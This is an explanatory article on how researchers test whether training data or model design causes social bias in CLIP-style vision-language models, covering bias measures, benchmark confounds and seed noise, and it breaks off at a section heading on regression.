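# Does the training data or the model cause social bias in vision-language models? How the question is tested and what the tests show

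## What the question asks, and of which models

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images paired with text. It can pick the best caption for a photograph or find photographs that match a phrase. Image search and automatic photo labelling use such models, and the image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion contain one. The models are trained on hundreds of millions of pairs, mostly from the public web. They learn stereotypes about people from these pairs, along with the names of objects. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) cites tests from 2021 in which CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, labelled Black faces "gorilla" or "thief". *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a CLIP model linked images representing homosexuality to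 words such as "vulgar" and images representing heterosexuality to words such as "blissful".

Researchers disagree about how much of this bias comes from the training data and how much comes from the model's size, architecture and training method. If the data is mostly responsible, a developer who wants a less biased model should collect or filter data differently, because redesigning the network would help little. If the model matters too, the developer can try changes that take less work than assembling a new collection of a billion images.

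Most of the evidence is about CLIP-style models, because hundreds of them are public and they differ in known ways. Models that generate text about images are newer and have more parts, and researchers have made fewer controlled comparisons of them.

### How a CLIP-style model learns

A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until matching images and captions get similar vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described this method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first tried training a network to write each caption word for word, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching whole captions to images.

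Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs. The encoders produce $N$ image vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$ and $N$ caption vectors $e_1, \dots, e_N$, and the program computes the similarity of every image to every caption. Of these $N \times N$ combinations, $N$ are real pairs and the other $N^2 - N$ are mismatches. The number that training tries to make small, the contrastive loss, is

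$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,e_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v_i,e_j)/\tau)}-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(e_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(e_i,v_j)/\tau)}\right]$$

The cosine, $\cos(v_i,e_i)$, measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first fraction compares image $i$'s similarity to its own caption with its similarity to all $N$ captions in the batch, so it acts as the probability the model assigns to the right caption. The negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The second fraction does the same for caption $i$ and all $N$ images. The factor in front averages over both comparisons and all $N$ image-caption pairs.

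The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probability assigned to each caption. Suppose a batch holds two image-caption pairs, and an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other. At $\tau = 0.07$, the starting value Radford and colleagues used, the right caption gets a probability of 0.81 and the image's term in the loss is 0.21. At $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value they allowed, the same cosines give a probability above 0.9999 and a term near zero. Training adjusts $\tau$ along with the model's other parameters. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions as well as its own.

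Nothing in the loss formula refers to a social group, so Al Sahili and colleagues infer that any social signal must enter through the text. That is roughly right, but the captions need not mention the group. If most photographs captioned "nurse" show women, training the model to match those images to the word "nurse" also links the word to whatever the images have in common, including women's faces. The strength of that link also depends in principle on the encoder, so the loss alone does not show whether the data or the model causes the bias. If an encoder can detect a stethoscope or a hospital ward, those cues already lower the loss, and the face contributes less than it would if the encoder missed them.

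After training, the model can sort images into categories it was not trained on, a task called zero-shot classification. The user writes each category as a caption ("a photo of a dog"), and the model assigns the image to the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Most bias tests use the same method with photographs or names of people from different groups.

### What a developer chooses

On the data side, a developer chooses which collection the pairs come from (the source), how many distinct pairs to use (the size) and which pairs to keep (the curation). The developer can curate the pairs by applying hand-written rules or a filtering model, removing duplicates, or balancing groups.

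The model side has more settings. The architecture of the image encoder is usually either a convolutional network such as ResNet, which slides small filters across the picture, or a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into square patches and relates them to one another. The parameter count is the number of adjustable values in the network. In a name like ViT-B/32, the letter after the hyphen gives the size of the network (base, large, huge, giant), and the number after the slash gives the width of each patch in pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 49 patches by ViT-B/32 and 256 by ViT-L/14. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, the most common "bigger model" comparison in this literature, therefore changes both the parameter count and the patch size.

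The tokenizer splits a caption into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's vocabulary has 49,152 entries, all in lower case. Batch size is the $N$ in the formula. Samples seen, the measure of training length, is the number of pairs processed in training, including repeats, so it can exceed the data size. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a budget of 12.8 billion samples, which allows two passes over a set of 6.4 billion pairs or four over a set half as large. OpenAI made 32 passes over 400 million pairs, which is also 12.8 billion samples.

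Anyone comparing these settings depends on OpenCLIP, an open-source program for training CLIP-style models that has also become a public library of checkpoints, a checkpoint being one released set of trained weights. Ghate and colleagues studied 131 of them, nine from OpenAI and the rest from OpenCLIP and a related study, with between 102 million and 5 billion parameters. A few training sets recur throughout:

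- OpenAI's private set, WebImageText: 400 million web pairs whose text contains one of 500,000 search terms, with at most about 20,000 pairs per term. OpenAI never released it.
- LAION: 5.85 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. LAION-2B is the English part, 2.32 billion pairs, and LAION-400M is a smaller subset.
- CC12M: 12 million web pairs, screened for offensive content, in which the makers replaced people's names with a generic placeholder.
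- CommonPool and DataComp-1B: a pool of 12.8 billion Common Crawl pairs with faces blurred and explicit content removed, and a selection of 1.4 billion from it.
- DFN-2B and DFN-5B: sets that a trained filtering network picked out of very large pools such as CommonPool.
- MetaCLIP: Common Crawl pairs balanced across a list of terms modelled on OpenAI's.
- WebLI: 10 billion images with text in more than 100 languages, collected for a model named PaLI.

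Two others appear now and then: YFCC15M, 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr, and Merged2B, two billion pairs combined from public sources.

The line between data and model is less clean than this list suggests, because a model often did the curating. In *LAION-5B* (2022), Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues scored each candidate pair with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and dropped every English pair with a cosine below 0.28. Together with a similar cut for other languages, this removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates. LAION therefore partly reflects which pairs OpenAI's model scored as good matches. For DFN, Alex Fang and colleagues, in *Data Filtering Networks* (2023), train a filter on one dataset, use it to select a second dataset from a pool, and train the final model on that. According to *Filter Like You Test* (2025), the filter started from OpenAI's checkpoint and then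 trained on a private set of 350 million pairs. Studies of bias count all of this as "data", which is a reasonable convention, but it attributes any preference inherited from the filtering model to the data.

Gadre and colleagues list the settings of several well-known checkpoints side by side. The last column gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

| Training set | Distinct pairs | Samples seen | Image encoder | Accuracy (%) |
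|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private set | 0.4 billion | 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 75.5 |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 72.8 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 73.1 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 79.2 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | ViT-H/14 | 78.0 |

These scores measure accuracy rather than bias, but bias scores can be compared in the same way. The four ViT-L/14 models share an architecture and a training length but differ in data, and their accuracy varies by 6.4 points. The two LAION-2B models share their data, but one has both a larger encoder and more than twice the training. Because these two factors change together, they are confounded, and the 4.9-point difference in accuracy cannot be attributed to either one alone.

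Even the most closely matched comparison, between OpenAI's models and those trained on LAION-400M, involves a difference in batch size. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained OpenCLIP models with batches of 86,000 to 88,000 pairs, well over twice the size of OpenAI's. In their control experiments, batch size changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, but this doesn't show whether its effect on bias is as small.

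Cherti and colleagues also found an interaction, meaning here that the effect of data size depended on how long the models trained. For the smaller encoders, going from 400 million to 2 billion pairs brought no gain, and sometimes a loss, when training stopped at 3 or 13 billion samples. At 34 billion samples, the larger set was clearly better. A question about the effect of data size on these models therefore has to specify the length of training.

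### How the dispute arose

The dispute over whether the data or the model causes bias became public in June 2020, over a system called PULSE. Researchers at Duke University had built it to turn a pixelated face into a sharp one. It searches the output of StyleGAN, a network that generates faces, for a sharp face that matches the input when pixelated. A user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man.

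Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the face generator had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led AI ethics research at Google, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the exchange. In a thread of 17 posts the next day, LeCun said he had not meant that data is the only source of bias, and listed five sources: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. But he still argued that data had become the main source, because modern networks learn their own features from raw input instead of depending on features that engineers design by hand.

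Several replies were about the mathematics. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that on the whole American population, a system trained to minimise average error would make almost everyone look white, while one that minimised median error might make more people look Black. Maxim Raginsky objected that researchers treat learning as an interaction of architecture, data, algorithm and loss function, but drop that view when they discuss bias. Google's David Ha said that if the field measures progress on biased data, it will gradually select designs that suit that data (quoted in Synced, 2020).

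The best evidence in the episode came from the artist Mario Klingemann, who kept the same StyleGAN model, started the search from different random points, and got more varied faces from the same pixelated image of Obama, as The Verge (2020) reported in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white …*. The training data stayed fixed and the output changed. This evidence is only a handful of pictures. It also does not refute LeCun's Senegal example, which holds the method fixed and changes the data, because the data and the method can both affect the same system's output.

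In a tutorial that VentureBeat quoted, Gebru said that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics, and asked engineers to look at whom their technology is used against. Comparing model checkpoints cannot settle the social part of the dispute.

A year later, Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, gave the technical half its fullest statement in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021). She starts with why data is hard to fix. To rebalance a training set, a developer has to know in advance which attributes matter and have labels for them and for everything that could stand in for them. This is seldom feasible for large collections of images or text, so some bias will remain in the data, and how the model handles that bias becomes important.

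Hooker then lists choices that change the outcome on the same data. Compressing a network lowers accuracy most on rare groups. Techniques that protect privacy by clipping and adding noise to the training signal lower accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Networks also learn rare and difficult examples late, so stopping training early lowers accuracy on those examples in particular. This is good evidence that model design can matter, but it comes largely from error rates on under-represented groups. A stereotype in a CLIP-style model is different because it is an association that the model may have learned from a great many examples. Hooker's essay shows that data cannot be the only factor in general, but it does not measure how much the model contributes to CLIP-style bias.

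### Three meanings of "drives"

Al Sahili and colleagues call data source "the primary driver" of bias patterns. Ghate and colleagues call the choice of training set the most significant predictor of bias. These may not be the same finding, because saying that a factor "drives" bias can mean at least three things, and a factor can have a strong effect in one sense and none in another.

The plainest meaning of the question is how far the bias score moves when a developer changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. LeCun's Senegal example and Klingemann's demonstration are both claims of this kind, and Al Sahili and colleagues try to measure such effects by comparing checkpoints. There is no single effect of "the data", because the effect of replacing OpenAI's dataset with LAION can differ from the effect of replacing it with CC12M.

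The question can also be about how much of the difference in bias among existing models a factor explains. Suppose every developer trained on the same biased dataset. The models would still differ somewhat in bias because they differ in size and design, and the data would explain none of those differences. The data could still cause all the bias, in the sense that no model would show any if the dataset were not skewed.

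Numbers make the gap easier to see. In this invented case the bias score is the sum of a part from the data and a part from the model's size:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral dataset | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dataset A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Dataset B | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The share of variance that data explains depends on which models people happened to build. If the four models trained on A and B are the only ones that exist, data explains 80 per cent of the variance in their scores and size explains 20 per cent. If only the two models trained on A exist, size explains all of the variance and data explains none. A developer who replaces A with the neutral dataset lowers the score by 0.5 in both cases, so the effect of the swap does not depend on which models exist.

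The same caution applies when the model appears to have little effect. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture, but all 131 of their models use a transformer as the text encoder, and only 17 use a convolutional image encoder. With so little variation, architecture had little chance of explaining differences in bias, and they note themselves that the result is unsurprising for this reason.

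The third meaning is how well statistics of the training data predict a model's particular biases. An investigator might count how often captions about each of many groups contain pleasant words or words about crime, then check whether the model's associations follow the counts. Data can drive bias in this sense even if every model has the same training set, because the comparison is between groups and concepts within a single model. The test requires access to the data, so it can't be done with OpenAI's private set. The title of the paper by Ghate and colleagues describes bias as "predicted by pretraining data", but the predictor in their regression is the name of the dataset family, and they did not count anything inside the datasets.

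Even when the training data closely predicts a model's bias, the model can still contribute to it. Suppose the captions show gaps of 10, 20 and 30 percentage points between two groups on three traits, and the model shows gaps of 20, 40 and 60 on the same traits. The caption counts predict the pattern perfectly, with a correlation of 1, but the model has doubled every gap. This is bias amplification, in which a model shows a stronger group association than its training data contains. Amplification also makes it hard to say what percentage of the bias comes from the data and what percentage from the model. In this example, removing the skew from the data would remove the whole gap and removing the doubling would remove half of it, so the two shares add up to 150 per cent.

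## Choosing and checking a measure of bias

To test whether the data or the model changes a bias, an investigator first has to measure the bias as a number. Most studies of CLIP-style models use one or more of four measures: the association score, Max Skew, harm rate and worst-group accuracy. The choice matters because the same change in training can raise one measure and lower another.

### The association score

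The association score, $d$, compares positions in a model's vector space. The investigator picks two sets of items that stand for social groups, $X$ and $Y$, a set of pleasant items $A$ and a set of unpleasant items $B$. The items can be images or words. For each group item $w$, the investigator takes its average cosine with the pleasant items and subtracts its average cosine with the unpleasant ones. The score $d$ is the standardized difference between the two groups:

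$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose $X$ holds two photographs of young people and $Y$ two photographs of old people. One young face has an average cosine of 0.24 with the pleasant words and 0.21 with the unpleasant ones, so its $s$ is 0.03. The other young face has an $s$ of 0.05, and the old faces have values of 0.01 and 0.03. The mean is 0.04 for the young faces and 0.02 for the old ones. Dividing the difference, 0.02, by the standard deviation of all four values, 0.016, gives $d = 1.22$. With groups of equal size, $d$ always lies between −2 and 2.

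Dividing by the standard deviation lets the investigator compare models whose cosines spread over different ranges, but it discards the absolute size of the difference. If all four values of $s$ were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.22. In this example, every photograph is closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, so a model that labelled each face with the closer set would call all four people pleasant. A high $d$ shows that the model places one group nearer to pleasantness than another, but it does not measure how often the model produces harmful outputs.

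It also covers only the association the investigator chose to test. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests on race, gender and age, with flowers against insects and instruments against weapons as a baseline. They set the signs so that a positive $d$ matches a documented human stereotype. For gender, that means women lie closer to pleasant items than men do. A model could score zero on this test and still link women to nursing and men to engineering.

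The choice of items affects the result too. When Ghate and colleagues kept the same models but replaced the usual pleasant and unpleasant items with words and images that human raters had scored, the variance of $d$ across models and tests fell by 4.8 per cent overall and by 34 per cent in the text-only tests.

### Max Skew and harm rate

Max Skew and harm rate count the labels a model gives in zero-shot classification. Al Sahili and colleagues include captions about crime among the categories. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of two groups that receive a given label, Max Skew is

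$$S_{A,B}=\frac{|p_A-p_B|}{\min(p_A,\,p_B)}$$

which equals the larger rate divided by the smaller, minus one. Where there are more than two groups, they average over all pairs. FairFace, a set of cropped face photographs, has seven racial groups and therefore 21 pairs. Harm rate is the share of all photographs that receive the label, whichever group they belong to. The table works out both for two groups of equal size.

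| Rate in group A | Rate in group B | Max Skew | Gap in percentage points | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 0.5 | 4 | 10% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.0 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 1.0 | 20 | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Max Skew is the same in the second and third rows, although the model applies the label to twenty times as many people in the third. In the last row, the model gives half of all people an insulting label, yet Max Skew is zero. Harm rate detects that case but cannot show who is harmed. Max Skew also doesn't measure the direction of bias, so a model that completely reversed a stereotype would have the same score.

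Max Skew is unstable as well as hard to interpret when labels are rare. The FairFace subset that Al Sahili and colleagues use has about 1,560 faces in each racial group. Suppose a model's true rate of crime labels is 1 per cent in two of these groups. The expected count is 16 in each, but chance could easily give 12 and 20, which produces a Max Skew of 0.67 even though the true rates are equal. At a true rate of 20 per cent, an equally likely deviation gives about 297 and 329, a Max Skew of 0.11. If one group receives no crime labels, the formula divides by zero.

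The choice of measure affects published results. On FairFace, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave crime labels to 13 per cent of faces, with a Max Skew of 0.23 between men and women. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B gave them to 3 per cent, with a Max Skew of 2.65. These figures imply rates for the two groups of about 14.3 and 11.7 per cent with the OpenAI model, and 4.7 and 1.3 per cent with the LAION model. The LAION model is more than ten times as biased by Max Skew, but its gap in percentage points is 3.4, compared with 2.7 for the OpenAI model.

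In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by averaging plain differences. For each occupation, they take the probability that the model assigns to the occupation's name rather than to an empty caption, and subtract the average for women from the average for men. On this kind of scale, the second row of the table scores 0.01 and the third 0.20.

Other researchers use the name Max Skew for a different quantity. They use the model to find the $k$ photographs closest to a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a doctor", and compute $\max_g \log(f_g/f'_g)$, where $f_g$ is group $g$'s share of those photographs and $f'_g$ is its share of the whole collection. If a collection has as many men as women and 600 of the top 1,000 photographs show men, the score is $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$. The relative-gap formula gives 0.5 for the same result, so scores from the two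 versions are not comparable. The logarithmic version cannot exceed 0.69 for two equal groups, and it works better for rare labels because it always uses $k$ photographs.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy suits tasks that have a right answer. The investigator divides the test images into groups, computes accuracy in each, and reports the lowest:

$$\text{WGA}=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

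Here $D_g$ is the set of images in group $g$, $y$ is the correct label and $f(x)$ is the model's answer. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) applies this measure to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The model has to decide whether the person in each photograph has blond hair. Combining hair colour with gender gives four groups. Blond men are the rarest, and a model that uses gender as a clue to hair colour will get them wrong.

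An invented test of 1,000 photographs shows how much an average can hide:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Other women | 450 | 414 | 92% |
| Other men | 380 | 361 | 95% |
| Blond men | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Overall accuracy is 92 per cent, but worst-group accuracy is 50 per cent. Worst-group accuracy shows this failure, but it can't be used for labels like "criminal" or "friendly", because a face can't show whether they are correct. A low score can also mean that the model is poor at the task in general. A model that classified half of every group correctly would also score 50 per cent, even though its accuracy didn't differ between groups.

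Sarridis and colleagues also use UrbanCars, where the model classifies cars as city or country cars while the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may suggest the wrong type. The two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups, none of them social. Results on UrbanCars show how readily a model takes shortcuts, but they are evidence about social bias only if the same tendency produces stereotypes about people.

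Worst-group accuracy is less steady than average accuracy because it depends on one group, which is often small. In the table above, a single photograph of a blond man changes it by five points. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) reports a CLIP model's results on Waterbirds, a bird-recognition test, over three random seeds. Average accuracy was 77.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.0, and worst-group accuracy was 50.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4. All three runs used the same trained model, so the variation came from the choice of test images and from a random step in dividing them into regions.

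### What else is in the photographs

A bias test compares photographs of men with photographs of women, but the photographs also differ in other ways. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four widely used collections of everyday photographs with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They trained a small classifier to predict a person's gender using only a list of the objects in the picture. It was right 71 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A classifier that used only the background, with the person blacked out, was right 58 to 66 per cent of the time.

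They then altered these features and measured the bias again. They masked 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the objects, blurred the background around the person, shifted the colours or changed the brightness. People shown 200 of the most strongly altered pictures still agreed with the original gender labels at least 99.5 per cent of the time. For five CLIP-style models, the team computed the logarithmic Max Skew of the top 1,000 photographs for 182 neutral phrases about character and occupation.

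Masking a tenth of the objects changed ViT-B/32's bias score by 16.6 per cent on average. Altering brightness, the feature with the weakest link to gender, usually changed scores by less than 2 per cent. In all 20 combinations of model and collection, masking a tenth of the objects lowered the bias score and lightly blurring the background raised it. Random disturbance would not produce such a consistent pattern, so the models use these features.

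The scores on PHASE show what this does to a ranking. SigLIP and CoCa are variants of CLIP with somewhat different training objectives.

| Model | Original photographs | A tenth of objects masked | Background lightly blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.180 | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.185 | 0.153 | 0.228 |
| CoCa ViT-L/14 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.209 |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.205 | 0.174 | 0.228 |
| SigLIP ViT-S/14 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.247 |

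Of the five models, ViT-B/32 was the least biased on the original photographs and the most biased when the background was lightly blurred. The blur changed its score by 0.07, while the five models' scores on the original photographs differed by less than 0.03. On COCO-gender, the same blur did not change the order of the models.

Hirota and colleagues found larger percentage changes in models that generate text, but some of these are large because the starting values were small. LLaVA-OneVision's gap between men and women in "yes" answers on COCO-gender rose from 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points after a light blur, which they report as a 166 per cent change.

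They conclude that current benchmarks measure responses to incidental features rather than actual gender bias. That conclusion is too strong if the concern is what users see. Someone who searches for "doctor" and gets mostly men is looking at a biased result, whether the model responded to the faces or to the stethoscopes. The finding is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. For example, a smaller patch size might help an encoder recognize backgrounds, and so change its bias score on PHASE without changing how it treats men and women in otherwise identical pictures. Masking also blacks out parts of the photographs, and a model may react to the black areas.

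Hirota and colleagues propose reporting each bias score together with its sensitivity to such alterations. They also suggest a combined score, $\text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the relative change under alteration and $\alpha$ is a weight. They consider a model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10 per cent more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50 per cent. The combined score ranks the models in that order only if $\alpha$ is above 2, and they do not specify a value for $\alpha$, so reporting bias and sensitivity separately is safer.

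FairFace crops each photograph to the face, which removes most of the scene and can change the result a great deal. For the ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, Al Sahili and colleagues measured a gender Max Skew for crime labels of 0.45 on FairFace and 1.86 on PATA, whose photographs include the surroundings.

### Bias in one kind of picture

A single score for a whole collection can also hide differences within it. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested the 29 models that Cherti and colleagues had trained on LAION data. For each photograph in PHASE, they checked whether the model ranked the right caption among its top five, and they compared the success rates for different groups. Their measure converts the rates into shares $p_a$ that add up to one and computes $\sum_a p_a\log(p_a/q_a)$, where $q_a$ is the share each group would have if all the rates were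 equal. Success rates of 60 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women become shares of 0.545 and 0.455, which give a score of 0.004. Rates of 6 and 5 per cent give the same score, so this measure, like Max Skew, ignores the absolute size of a gap.

The team clustered the photographs in each model's vector space and kept the sets of photographs that all 29 models grouped together. Five sets had at least 100 photographs: watermarked pictures, sports, music, people walking and guitars. The team then ranked the models by bias on the whole collection and by bias within each set, and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings put the models in the same order.

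| | Watermarked | Sports | Music | Walking | Guitars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Skin tone | 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | – |

Only the correlations for watermarked pictures are statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars.

Part of this disagreement is probably noise. In a set of 100 photographs, half of them of women, a model with a true success rate of 60 per cent for everyone would often show a ten-point gap by chance. Testing all the models on the same photographs removes only some of this error, and Ramos and colleagues do not estimate how much remains. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a low overall bias score is less biased on a particular kind of picture, but it is weaker evidence that overall and local bias are unrelated.

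### The noise floor

Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different models if their random seeds differ. The seed is a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. The noise floor is how much the bias score varies when only the seed changes. If two models' scores differ by less than that, the difference is not evidence that the data or the model's design affected the score.

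Most evidence on seed noise in bias scores comes from text models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that five identically trained copies of BERT, Google's language model, had different stereotypical associations. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies that differed only in their seed. They used each copy in a system that decides which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score was the correlation, across occupations, between the system's preference for female pronouns and the share of workers who are women.

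Accuracy was similar across seeds, at 62.6 per cent with a spread of 1.2, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from training the pronoun system on top of BERT, but a large part came from BERT's own seed. A researcher who tested only one copy of BERT could have reported almost no gender bias or a great deal of it, depending on the seed.

Sellam and colleagues also showed how to detect an effect despite the noise. They trained each of the 25 copies further on text with randomly swapped gender pronouns, and compared each copy's bias score before and after. The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.26. That drop is much smaller than the range across seeds, but it was clearly significant in the paired comparison ($p = 0.001$).

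They then asked whether training on swapped text from the start would reduce bias further. Because these were new models, pairing was impossible, so they repeatedly resampled both the seeds and the occupations with replacement and counted how often the difference changed sign. The further fall of 0.06 was not significant ($p = 0.13$). If they had resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, they would have obtained $p = 0.005$ and reported an improvement.

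Seeds also change which stereotypes a model learns. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, a 2022 paper, compared gender-bias scores for individual professions between runs with different seeds and found a correlation of about 0.60. This limits how well training data can predict a model's biases. Both runs used the same data, so if seed noise is independent between runs, even the best possible predictor based on the data could reach a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.60}=0.77$ with a single run.

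Later results are mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined fifty pre-training runs of language models and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two outlier runs whose training loss had spiked. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases (errors of judgement, not social stereotypes) in models fine-tuned with three seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, but averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern.

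The most detailed recent measurement concerns speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech model with up to six seeds and five levels of audio compression, and measured how unequal its error rates were across groups of speakers. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3 per cent of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3 per cent. But compression accounted for 87.5 per cent of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8 per cent in the age gap. Investigators therefore have to estimate noise separately for each bias.

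Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. Error rates on held-out speech from the training source differed by only 0.04 points across the six seeds, but on a more varied collection they differed by 8.57 points. The usual error bars were also too narrow because they reflect only the choice of test recordings. For the group with the most errors, results spanned 4.68 points across the seeds, while the error bar spanned 1.76 points.

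Ginjala and colleagues use the spread to set a threshold for telling two models apart. If the score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and 95 per cent of such differences fall within $1.96\times\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2.77\,\sigma$. Their $\sigma$ for the ethnicity gap was 0.108, so two single runs have to differ by more than 0.30. Averaging three runs of each model lowers the threshold to $2.77\,\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.17. A $\sigma$ estimated from six runs is rough, and they describe their requirements as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

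The seed mattered less with a larger and more varied training set. It had a larger effect than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours of speech, but in only 6 of 30 at 960 hours. Longer training on the same data did not reduce its effect. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, left 78 per cent of the spread in the ethnicity gap, which suggests that the spread comes mainly from the order of the training examples. Ganesh and colleagues (2023) had reached the same conclusion for other classifiers in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. Some of the difference between two models' bias scores may therefore come from random variation in training rather than from the content of the data or the design of the network.

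There is little evidence for CLIP-style models, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent of the 25 BERT copies. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) re-examined a method for making CLIP fairer, and the standard deviations of its fine-tuned models' results often exceeded the differences between methods. However, fine-tuning is a short final stage, and its noise may differ from that of pre-training.

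For pre-training, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues come closest to providing a threshold for seed noise. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs, with three seeds for every setup. To decide whether balancing the data helped, they used a signed-rank test, which checks whether a change moves the score in the same direction across many setups and gives larger changes more weight. This protects their conclusions from seed noise, but it does not provide a threshold for comparing two public checkpoints, since most public checkpoints come from a single run.

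### A rule for comparing models

A factor's effect should count only if it exceeds the noise floor and holds under more than one measure. A second measure is needed even with many seeds, because averaging over runs reduces random variation but not distortion from the test itself. For example, if the image backgrounds in PHASE affect an encoder's score, they will affect it in every run.

The measures also need to be of different kinds, because two versions of Max Skew on the same photographs share most of their weaknesses, while an association score and a count of labels share fewer. For example, Ghate and colleagues found that filtered training sets tend to go with higher association scores, but Sarridis and colleagues found that they tend to go with better worst-group accuracy. When measures conflict like this, a claim about the effect of filtering has to name the measure used.

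Few comparisons of public checkpoints can show directly that a difference in bias is larger than the variation between training runs with different random seeds, because that variation is unknown. An investigator can still resample the test images, which gives a lower limit on the uncertainty, and check whether the difference recurs in several independently trained pairs of models. A difference that fails either check is too weak to attribute to the data or the model.

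## Regression across many released models

An investigator can run a regression on all the available checkpoints, instead of comparing two, to estimate how the bias score changes with one factor when the others stay the same. In the largest analysis of this kind, Ghate and colleagues ran 26 association tests on each of 131 checkpoints and fitted one regression to the resulting 3,406 scores.

The tests cover five comparisons: race, gender, age and the two baselines without people. Each comparison has four versions, because the items that represent the groups can be images or text, and so can the pleasant and unpleasant items, which makes 20 sets of tests. Some sets contain more than one test. For example, the text versions of the race comparison use two lists of names and one list of descriptive terms.

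### The equation

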